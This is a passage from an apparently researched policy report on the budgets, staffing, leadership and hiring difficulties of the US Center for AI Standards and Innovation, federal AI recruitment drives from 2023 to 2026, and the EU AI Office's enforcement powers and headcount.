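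Outsiders cannot easily judge how good CAISI's tests are. The 40 evaluations could range from a month's work on a dangerous model to a quick run through a standard set of questions. In July 2026 NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* observed that CAISI had revealed little about how it evaluates language models. The developers' system cards that credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities credited CAISI with none. CAISI may have found fewer because it has fewer people. It may also have spent its time measuring dangerous abilities, for which a model without safeguards is more useful, or reported its findings through classified channels.

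### What $10 million buys

Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Inflation has cut the real value of that budget while models have become more numerous and capable. CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which is meant for improving federal agencies' technology. This gives it about $15 million to spend in 2026. The loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff because CAISI has no guarantee of other money when it runs out.

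If each employee costs $250,000 a year, the basic appropriation would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing, travel, office space or outside contracts. The $250,000 assumes a senior federal salary of about $185,000 plus roughly a third more for pension, health insurance and payroll taxes. At $200,000 each, the appropriation would pay for 50 people, and at $300,000, 33.

Few testing bodies could spend their whole budget on pay, so AISI's spending per employee is a useful check. Its budget is £66 million, or about $89 million at $1.35 to the pound, and it has about 200 staff. That is roughly $445,000 per employee, much of which must go on things other than pay. The table applies both figures to the sums under discussion in Washington.

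| Annual funding for CAISI | Origin of the figure | Staff at $250,000 each, before any computing | Staff at AISI's total spending per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation, fiscal 2026 | 40 | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | 60 | 34 |
| $20 million | The bill H.R. 9363 | 80 | 45 |
| $100 million | Estimate by the bill's sponsor | 400 | 225 |

Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If AISI has 200 people, CAISI has fewer than 67, which is consistent with the estimate that its current funding covers 60. A staff of that size would leave almost no money for computing, unless some of them cost less than assumed or are on loan from agencies that still pay them.

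Published comparisons with AISI disagree because they treat the loan differently. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. It adds this year's share of the loan to CAISI's $10 million appropriation, for a total of $15 million, and AISI's $89 million is 5.9 times that. The Associated Press counts only the appropriation and puts CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of AISI's. At the exchange rate used here, the fraction is closer to one-ninth, so the Associated Press probably used a slightly lower figure for the British budget. Transformer's ratio is a better guide to what CAISI can spend in 2026, while the Associated Press's is a better guide to what it can count on once the loan is gone.

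Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors H.R. 9363, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year. That would give it slightly more money than AISI and, at AISI's rate of spending, slightly more staff. His bill would authorize only $20 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources attribute the lower figure to a House rule that keeps such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. Congress would still have to appropriate even that amount in a separate law.

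Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources." He said that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted CAISI to recruit them for "tours of duty." AISI's researchers use the same phrase, but AISI can offer them its talent allowance.

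### Filling one post

*NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported that CAISI invited AI experts in March 2026 to express interest in working there. A formal notice that NIST published the same year advertises for a Member of Technical Staff, a title borrowed from the AI companies, on CAISI's Frontier Assessment team. The job combines work that several people might share at an AI company: devising and running evaluations of American and foreign models, conducting machine-learning experiments, building the software that the tests run on, and explaining the results to officials.

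The notice places the job in the federal series for information technology, which also covers staff who run agencies' networks and help desks. Every candidate, including those who have spent years training models to refuse dangerous requests, must therefore have experience "related to IT" that demonstrates four competencies: attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. Customer service includes knowing the available products and being committed to quality.

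The requirements that fit the work come afterwards. The lower of the two grades requires a year of specialized experience at a suitable level, including a technical understanding of machine learning or software engineering. The higher grade requires advanced expertise and experience leading technical teams. Because either field is enough for the lower grade, a good web developer with some experience of AI projects could meet the minimum. Education doesn't count toward the minimum, so a new PhD whose thesis was on deceptive models must present the research as work experience.

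Candidates have two pages to do this, and reviewers disregard anything beyond that. Academic researchers usually keep a much longer list of publications, and if they send it, reviewers may not see the evidence that would have qualified them. The limit saves reviewers time, and researchers who have read the instructions can easily comply. But it favors applicants from inside government, because most people at AI companies are unfamiliar with federal applications.

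Direct-hire authority removes some of the harm because candidates aren't ranked, so the generic competencies only set a minimum. A manager like Christiano could pick the best machine-learning researcher on the list. But the manager will never see a qualified candidate if the person checking the minimum can't recognize relevant experience described in unfamiliar words. AISI tests its technical candidates' skills, whereas the American notice describes only a review of the résumé, an optional cover letter and supporting documents. Managers can also interview candidates.

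Other conditions may deter applicants. The person hired must pass a drug test, which could exclude California researchers who use cannabis legally under state law. Displaced federal employees can claim priority if they are rated well qualified. None of these rules is unreasonable on its own, but a candidate with an offer from Anthropic would have to accept all of them for a fraction of the pay, and may then spend the first year on probation.

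### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he brought recent knowledge of frontier models that the center's testers would otherwise have had to look for at those companies. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out on Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Commerce gave Mitchell a milder account, saying it picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

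The Post's anonymous sources said officials objected to his time at Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restriction, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Yet while the government turned him away, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos, according to an Axios report relayed by Mitchell.

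A director from Anthropic would have raised a question of impartiality, especially because CAISI deals with so few developers. Applying the usual conflict-of-interest rules would have been inconvenient for CAISI, but probably less so than restarting the search. Removing Burns also gave other Anthropic researchers a reason not to leave well-paid jobs for CAISI, since the White House might reject them over their employment history after they had already resigned.

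Chris Fall, who replaced him, was a more conventional choice. He had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and worked for more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. He had a doctorate in neuroscience and a first degree in mechanical engineering. He knew how government pays for science and could rely on Christiano and others to understand the models. Such an arrangement can work well if the scientific manager has the standing to get the specialists' findings to decision-makers.

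Fall's standing was uncertain from the start. CAISI had only a minor role in the June decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although Fall held technical meetings with the company. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. It named Commerce as a participant, but not CAISI. Fall resigned that month, after about three months in the post. The administration didn't give a reason, and the public record doesn't suggest one.

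Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director of CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. He still held both jobs in early November. Raman is a capable scientist, but he also has to run the rest of NIST. For more than three months, CAISI had no full-time director to argue for its budget, reassure job candidates or insist on a place at White House meetings.

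### The halt to public reports

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause publication of its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order on frontier AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

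A reasonable argument for secrecy is that a detailed report on how a model breaks into computer networks could help a criminal do it. However, CAISI's public reports included assessments of Chinese models that anyone could already download. Warning about flaws in those models helps businesses that are considering them, and a hostile government can examine the models itself.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made this argument in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, which his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He cited CAISI's work on security vulnerabilities in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and said that open findings help other researchers build better tests. He also supported the NSA's role and asked that it work with CAISI. So the objection to secrecy didn't come only from people who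 want stricter regulation.

The White House, by contrast, declined to publicly release its framework for evaluating models after reviewing it in August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organization, argued that such secrecy lets people suspect that a company's model passed because of its political connections, or was blocked because it lacked them. Cato accepts that officials should withhold details useful to an attacker, but thinks they can do so without hiding everything.

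The halt seems to have covered reports on particular models rather than all of CAISI's work. Under its new name, the center published guidance on NIST's website about preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI systems, and in November it was still asking for comments on its draft about uplift. Companies can use such guidance to improve their own tests, but the public can't learn from it how any one model performed, and outside scientists can't use it to find mistakes in CAISI's evaluations.

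Secrecy also makes CAISI less attractive to researchers, who build their reputations on published work. A researcher who spends two years writing reports that future employers can't read has less to show for it. National security agencies recruit good people under the same condition, but they can offer a career and well-established training. CAISI offers an appointment of up to four years, during which the center's name, leader and priorities may change.

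### Closer to the White House

On October 12, 2026, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to manage CAISI jointly with him. If so, they already shared control in April, around the time of Burns's removal, and Budd had good reason to write to them instead of Lutnick. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions.

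In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals against people still working there. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. It is unclear whether the former officials were describing the October plan or an arrangement that replaced it.

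Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings that embarrass a favored company, or exaggerate findings about one that has fallen out with the president. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organization, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, and that this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. CAISI's record in 2026 lends some support to these worries. The White House had removed a director over a former employer, and one of the two men the senior officials were to report to had helped stop the public reports.

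Others think the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The center's main weakness in the first half of the year was that officials could ignore it, and Kratsios had told Congress that it needed more resources. Testers who can speak directly to decision-makers are more likely to influence them than testers whose memos must go through NIST and Commerce. Jade Leung's two jobs gave AISI similar access in Britain.

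CAISI had only limited independence to lose. Commerce is part of the executive branch, and the White House was able to choose CAISI's director and suppress its reports while the old reporting line was still in place. NIST did provide some distance, along with a reputation for neutral measurement that companies and foreign governments trust. A formal transfer would at least have made clear who was responsible. With an informal line, if a member of Congress asks why a finding changed, Commerce and the White House may each say the other decided. The extra money had not appeared by early November either, when the Associated Press still put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year.

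### Putting the center into law

No statute gives CAISI its present duties, which include managing the voluntary agreements, testing foreign models and coordinating other agencies' work on AI risks. A future commerce secretary could drop these duties without asking Congress. H.R. 9363 would write the center into law, and the House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. OpenAI had also called for a stronger CAISI earlier that month. A company that expects some government testing may well prefer a single expert center it already knows.

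The bill also asks for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and a finding that delays an American company's product could conflict with that purpose. Transformer's sources said that some lawmakers had considered the departments of Energy, War and State as alternatives. Energy has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. But if CAISI moved, it would have to replace NIST's flexible pay system and authority to hire directly, and a center inside the War Department might find it harder to recruit researchers who object to military work.

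Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within Commerce, and have it license the private auditors of AI companies. In July, Transformer wrote that the draft had almost no chance in the current Congress because it would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept.

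Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the smaller bill to let CAISI do slightly more of what it already does, and do it slightly better. Establishing CAISI in law could help it recruit, since candidates would have less reason to fear that it might close during a four-year appointment. But that alone would not require developers to hand over models or a president to read the results. It also would not necessarily have protected Burns, unless Congress had limited the White House's grounds for removing a director.

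## US federal recruitment drives and dismissals, 2023 to 2026

The US government has tried twice since 2023 to hire AI staff in bulk. Former officials told Time that the government pushed out most of the first group of recruits before the second drive began (Bennett, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*). Few of the jobs in either drive seem to have involved frontier models, but CAISI has to fill its own vacancies with people who have seen how the government treated those recruits.

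### The talent surge

In 2021 a national commission on AI and security called the government's "alarming talent deficit" the great obstacle to being ready for AI by 2025, according to Lawfare. To reduce the deficit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, which launched a "National AI Talent Surge" and a task force to run it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, then eased hiring rules for other agencies. It let them use direct-hire authority for AI posts in six occupations, including data scientist, computer engineer and program analyst. They could also appoint temporary staff for up to four years outside the competitive service, the part of the civil service that normally recruits by open competition, and adjust the qualifications for those posts.

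AI job applications to the government's technology programs rose by an average of 288% in the month after the order, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). Hiring was slower, and agencies used direct hire in only about 30% of their AI job announcements. By the end of March 2024, the task force had counted at least 172 hires. Agencies had made more than 150 of these themselves, and most of the rest were Presidential Innovation Fellows, senior technologists who spend a year advising an agency.

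The total number of AI hires passed 200 that summer, against a goal of 500 by September 2025, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. It reached about 250 after a year, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *US Tech Force*. The agencies reported their own numbers, and the task force's plans for 500 hires excluded the Defense Department, which expected to hire thousands. Agencies told the task force they needed more than 350 people beyond their planned hires.

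The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 13 of the order's management and talent requirements, and its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. But these were steps such as organizing the task force and setting up a White House AI council, and completing them on time did not mean the government had enough staff.

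The recruits' jobs varied widely. The task force counted "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which included data scientists and software engineers but also sociologists, civil rights lawyers, product managers and technical recruiters. Two fellowship programs expected to hire 114 technologists in 2024. Of these, 35 would specialize in AI and 51 would support AI work, leaving 28 who would do neither. The Department of Homeland Security used direct hire to recruit 50 people for work on air travel, border security, child sexual exploitation and cyber defense. Other recruits worked on cutting Social Security waiting times, simplifying tax returns and helping veterans track their medical care.

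The task force also promised that recruits would help make powerful AI models safe for the public. Its hiring figures are broken down by how people entered government, not by subject, so the number hired for this work is unknown, but most of the projects it described, though worthwhile, did not involve it. A data scientist who has spent two years on benefit claims has had no practice at getting a model to reveal a hidden goal, so CAISI could not simply borrow such a person to run an evaluation.

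Some recruits would also have lacked the tools to test AI. In a small survey of 161 federal employees, about half told the task force that they had no access to the data, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit AI, according to its report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (Executive Office of the President, 2024).

### Why the newest staff went first

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation alone did not end anyone's job, and his budget office kept some of the arrangements that came with the order, including a chief AI officer in each agency, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. The surge's recruits lost their jobs in a much larger effort to shrink the federal workforce, led at first by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce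 Changes* (2026) reports that agencies paid people to resign, dismissed probationary employees, laid off others and froze most hiring.

Recent hires had the least protection from dismissal. A new employee in the competitive service usually serves a year's probation, during which an agency can dismiss them with little notice and few rights of appeal. Outside the competitive service, employees often wait two years for full appeal rights. Staff hired on temporary appointments, which had made recruitment easier, were also easier to let go. In a formal layoff, agencies rank staff partly by length of service, which also puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

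The government had only recently started hiring AI specialists in large numbers. About a quarter of the federal job listings that asked for AI skills had appeared since the start of 2024, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). Many of the people who filled those jobs were therefore still on probation when the dismissals began in February 2025. Agencies chose whom to dismiss by date of hire, so they lost AI specialists without needing to target them.

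The administration also broke up teams with longer experience. It closed 18F, a group in the General Services Administration that had helped agencies build online services such as the free tax-filing program Direct File. It turned the U.S. Digital Service, a White House team of senior engineers, into the home of DOGE. The dismissals of probationary and short-term staff also included Presidential Innovation Fellows, according to a WIRED report cited in FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*.

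The best-known figure for the AI losses is an estimate by one recruiter, Angelica Quirarte, who had helped to hire about 250 AI experts. She told Bennett that about 10% of them remained in government, which would be around 25 people. She knew the group well, but she had resigned after 23 days under the new administration. The official data cannot confirm her figure because they classify staff by occupation, and an AI specialist may appear as a data scientist, a computer engineer or an IT specialist.

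Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reports from OPM's records that 19,519 technologists of all kinds left federal agencies between Trump's inauguration and the end of 2025. The net loss was 17,228, so agencies hired only about 2,300 in the same period. Across the whole workforce, GAO counted nearly 378,000 departures and about 127,000 hires in 2025. By these figures, the government replaced about one in three departing employees overall but fewer than one in eight departing technologists. The exemptions from the hiring freeze probably explain much of the difference, since they favored immigration enforcement, national security and public safety.

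### The argument over the cuts

The administration first argues that voters asked for a smaller government. Davis Ingle, a White House spokesman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Trump had a clear mandate to eliminate waste, fraud and abuse, and had made the government more efficient. The cuts exceeded OPM's plan, which was for about 300,000 departures and only one new hire for every four, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing*.

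Administration officials also deny that the cuts caused the shortage of technologists. OPM director Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist, told Nextgov/FCW that the government had lacked critical technical skills "for years, long before this administration." Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, conceded "quite a bit of disruption" but said he had not seen major systems fail. OPM described 92% of all departures as voluntary. Formal layoffs removed only about 450 technologists, though that count may leave out people dismissed during probation.

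Critics dispute that the departures were voluntary. The email that first offered employees paid resignation warned that the government could not guarantee their jobs, and many say they left under threat of a layoff. FEDmanager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number* reported that the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, called the departures a "forced exodus." The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* also objects on constitutional grounds, because Congress had funded these employees. By November 2025 the administration had cut the workforce by nearly 10%, well above the 6% that the president's budget proposed.

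There is also evidence of damage short of the major failures Barbaccia had in mind. The loss of technologists stalled the overhaul of a system that tracks diseases such as tuberculosis and slowed the modernization of tax systems. Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the Internal Revenue Service lost about 40% of its IT staff and that GAO found it was left with skills gaps that could hamper its plans to use AI. The Inquirer points out that the government spent more in 2025 than in 2024, but this is weaker evidence because payroll is a small part of federal spending, so the total could rise even if the cuts saved money.

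Kupor is right that the shortage is older than the cuts, and it was the reason for the surge. But the administration's argument is about how many people the government employs, and it does not justify using date of hire to choose whom to dismiss. An employer that wanted to keep scarce skills would have looked at what people could do before dismissing them. In early April 2025, when many of the surge's recruits were already gone, Trump's budget office told agencies to recruit people with practical experience of designing and deploying AI.

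### The Tech Force

On December 15, 2025, OPM announced a second recruitment drive, the US Tech Force. It plans to bring in about 1,000 early-career technologists a year, mostly for two-year terms. OPM finds, tests and screens the candidates, while agencies choose among them and pay their salaries. The most similar earlier program, the U.S. Digital Corps, has not taken in a new class since Trump returned to office.

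| | U.S. Digital Corps | US Tech Force |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 70 fellows in the 2024 class | Goal of 1,000 a year |
| Term | Two years | Usually two years |
| Federal grade on entry | GS-9 | GS-14 |
| Starting pay | $86,000 in Washington | $150,000–$200,000 |
| Afterwards | A permanent federal job | Government or industry, as the fellow prefers |

The pay figures come from Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). GS-14 is the second-highest grade on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, and usually takes years of experience to reach. A person familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that the candidates lacked the experience typical of that grade. In effect, OPM has used a senior grade to pay junior staff more than the scale would normally allow. Colleagues who took a decade to reach the same salary may resent this.

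By June 2026, 37 companies had joined Tech Force as partners, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Scale AI, the maker of DualChem. Anthropic is not among them. The partners provide training, help fellows find industry jobs afterwards, and nominate experienced managers to lead government teams temporarily.

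The managers must take unpaid leave or resign from their companies, but OPM expects them to keep their deferred compensation, such as shares that vest over several years. The Justice Department approved this plan in a March 2026 memo, which worried ethics experts. Senior engineers might otherwise have to give up a fortune to spend two years in government, but the arrangement leaves them with a stake in companies that may be selling to the government. The ordinary conflict-of-interest rules still apply, and LawAI expects that ethics offices will have to review cases individually as projects and holdings change. An engineer with OpenAI shares could rebuild a Treasury payments system with little risk of a conflict, but could hardly test OpenAI's models for CAISI.

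Kupor wanted the first cohort at work by the end of March 2026. The program had received 6,000 applications by February, and in April OPM sent agencies the last of three lists, which together named just over 700 screened candidates, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. The Treasury's chief information officer said that week that it had "already recruited over 100 people," though Kupor was not certain that anyone had started. By late May agencies had hired about 200 people, but only about ten were at work. That number rose to about 60 in June and about 500 by November 17, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). This was half the goal, more than seven months late. Most of the 500 started after June, however, so the program was working much better by the autumn than its first six months had suggested.

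Few of these recruits are likely to test frontier models. LawAI notes that OPM's list of Tech Force projects covers adopting AI, building applications, modernizing data and improving digital services, but not evaluating models. Kupor planned to have some of OPM's own fellows look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance. LawAI suggests adding model evaluation to the list, partly because it would attract good candidates, who can rarely combine such experience with national security work elsewhere.

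### Pay or process?

People usually blame the government's shortage of AI staff on either its pay or its hiring process. Federal law does limit pay, capping General Schedule salaries at about $197,000 in 2026. The Tech Force's highest offers are already at that cap, and bonuses can add only a limited amount.

Pay doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to recruiting early-career technologists. The Tech Force had six applicants for every place. The AI talent surge drew thousands of applicants, even though the AI and Tech Talent Task Force admitted that the government could not match private pay for technical roles. The Digital Corps could recruit at a salary of $86,000. Its largest class so far finished in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

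Federal agencies took an average of 101 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2024, according to OPM data reported by MeriTalk. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered agencies to cut this to under 80 days. OPM's *Merit Hiring Fact Sheet* (2025) proposes faster background checks and candidate lists that several agencies can share. The Tech Force uses shared lists and also hires outside the competitive service, where agencies can skip the usual rating and ranking. But 114 days after applications closed on February 2, about ten people had started work, so most of the first recruits waited longer than the federal average.

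Some of the delay came from unfamiliarity. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that agencies were not used to choosing from a central list, and that personnel officers were confused about whether they had to give priority to federal employees who had lost their jobs, though no such priority was required. An Energy Department official complained of slow onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's program for approving cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn in August that the preference for military veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave because of the post, which may discourage other officials from reporting problems in public.

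The cuts probably slowed the process as well. OPM lost 35% of its staff between the end of 2024 and March 2026, and more than half of those who left had at least 11 years of federal service, according to GAO findings reported by MeriTalk. OPM was therefore introducing a new central hiring system just after losing many of the people who best understood the old one. It had also not acted on GAO's 2023 recommendation to plan how to close its skills gaps.

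Figures on how many candidates refuse federal offers, and why, would be a better test of the two explanations. The closest substitute is the record of the Presidential Management Fellows, an older program for graduates that ended in 2025. Over its last ten years, about half of its finalists never got a federal job, which LawAI blames on slow hiring and an $8,000 fee that agencies had to pay OPM for each finalist they hired. The half without federal jobs includes both people who turned the government down and people whom no agency chose, so the data cannot show how many wanted more money.

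Resignations are also hard to interpret. In ordinary years, federal employees quit much less often than private-sector workers. This suggests that those who accept the pay usually find it tolerable, though good pensions and job security also keep them. The 2025 departures are almost useless as evidence about pay, because the government was offering employees money to leave.

The Tech Force raised pay and changed the hiring process at the same time, so its results cannot separate the effects of the two. My reading of the evidence does not extend to every kind of recruit. Six thousand applications from young engineers do not show that anyone with experience of training frontier models applied. For that small group the pay gap is many times wider, and a four-month delay matters more because they have other offers. AISI addressed the pay gap and the delay for its researchers, but neither American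 drive has done so for model testers.

### Two years and out

Almost all of these programs offer tours of duty, which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also wants for CAISI's testers. Kupor's argument for them is that government gets hard problems worked on by talented people, who can then take what they have learned into industry (Federal News Network, 2025, *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*). Short terms also suit people who would not commit to a career in government, and they bring in young staff. Employees under 30 made up only 7.9% of the federal workforce after the cuts, down from 8.9%. In August 2026 OPM set a goal that at least a third of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

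Two years can be long enough for fellows to do useful work. The U.S. Digital Corps' *Celebrating largest ever Digital Corps graduating cohort* describes two fellows who worked on federal oversight of organ transplants. They built a public dashboard that, according to the program, reduced the number of organs allocated out of sequence, and they led the first transfer of critical patient safety data from contractors' systems to the government's own. An agency that holds its own data can check a contractor's work, which is a large part of being an informed buyer. The account comes from the program itself, but the results are specific.

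The arrangement is weakest when the fellows leave, because somebody still has to maintain the dashboard, remember why the team designed it as it did, and notice when a contractor tries to undo the change. Brookings accepts tours of duty as an addition to the workforce but argues that modernization needs permanent staff with a technical career path. It also warns that officials who dislike a project can wait for the fellows' terms to run out. Waiting for a security clearance also shortens a fellow's useful time. Clearance typically takes two to six months or more, and a fellow who starts work before it comes through may spend the first quarter of a two-year term unable to see classified material. LawAI recommends interim clearances, which agencies use unevenly.

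The Tech Force also could not replace the staff who left. The 500 fellows at work in November equal about 3% of the net loss of technologists in 2025. At full strength, with two classes of 1,000 serving at once, the fellows would equal about 12% of that loss, and most would have far less experience than the people they replaced.

Critics also worry about the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the companies it deals with. Tech Force fellows learn from partner companies, may work under managers on leave from them, and can expect help in finding jobs there. This is mostly harmless for someone modernizing a benefits system, and may even be good for the public, since industry gains people who understand government. For a model tester, it would raise the same worry as at AISI, whose staff examine the models of their likely next employers. Permanent staff can leave for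 industry too, but fellows know from the start when they will need another job.

Several proposals would let more fellows stay in government. LawAI suggests that the White House let fellows who finish their term apply for permanent posts without competing against the general public, as former Peace Corps volunteers can. It also suggests sending some career officials to work in companies for a year or two, so that people who intend to remain in government bring knowledge back. In November 2026, a new House bill proposed a faster path from technology fellowships to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). This would help fellows who want to stay and now face a second round of federal hiring, but it would do less for a fellow who has an offer from OpenAI and whose government salary is already at the legal limit.

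## The EU AI Office: legal powers and a small technical unit

AISI and CAISI see unreleased models only when the developers agree. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to models since August 2, 2026, and a company that refuses could face a large fine. But only about 40 people work in its AI Safety unit, and its hiring rules exclude most of the world's AI researchers.

### What the office can demand

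The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with what the Act calls systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The duties took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate.

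*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the office's current powers. Under Article 91 of the Act, the office can require a company to hand over technical documentation, safety reports and other information. If the answers are inadequate, or if the office's scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must then provide access, which can include source code. Under Article 93, the office can order the company to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. In extreme cases, it can make the company restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

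A company can try to avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. The Commission has long settled competition cases this way. In an AI case, its officials would have to judge whether a promised safeguard would work, and the company has an incentive to offer the cheapest one the officials will accept.

The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Google's parent, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower limit, €7.5 million or 1%, for a company that ignores a request for information or refuses access. A law firm's guide published by Mondaq applies the 3% limit to those offenses too, and the 1% limit to companies that provide AI systems and give misleading information. The Croatian news site tportal, relaying a Politico report, also gives the 3% limit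 for refusing access. Christoph may have confused the two provisions.

Besides AI models, the office supervises products that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

### Counting the staff

Published figures for the whole office range from about 125 to 145 people, mainly because they come from different dates. Transformer reported more than 125 in September 2025, when the office planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official's figure of 145 at the end of July 2026. The office had therefore grown by fewer than 20 people in ten months, which was still short of the increase it had planned for the end of 2025.

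About half of the office's 145 staff work in four units that deal with subjects such as robotics, health research and innovation policy. The other two units do most of the enforcement. Regulation and Compliance had 34 staff, and AI Safety, known as A3, had 38. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined total of 71, one fewer than the official's figures.

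Other counts of A3 from the same week are almost identical. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and tportal gives 37. A couple of new arrivals would explain the difference. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a higher figure of "over 40" in a reply to a member of the European Parliament before the new powers took effect. She added that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Either a few people left before the end of July or she counted some, such as trainees or staff on loan, whom her officials left out.

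Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. That is roughly the size of either unit alone. She concluded that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed 38 more employees for the office and that the posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. AP's July 31 report made it sound as though they were about to start work, saying the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. The Commission's August announcement mentions a new scientific adviser and new tools for complaints and whistleblowers, but no extra staff. A3 already had 38 people, which may have added to the confusion.

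Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the compliance and safety units need at least 200 staff between them. They had 72 when enforcement began.

### How to get a job there

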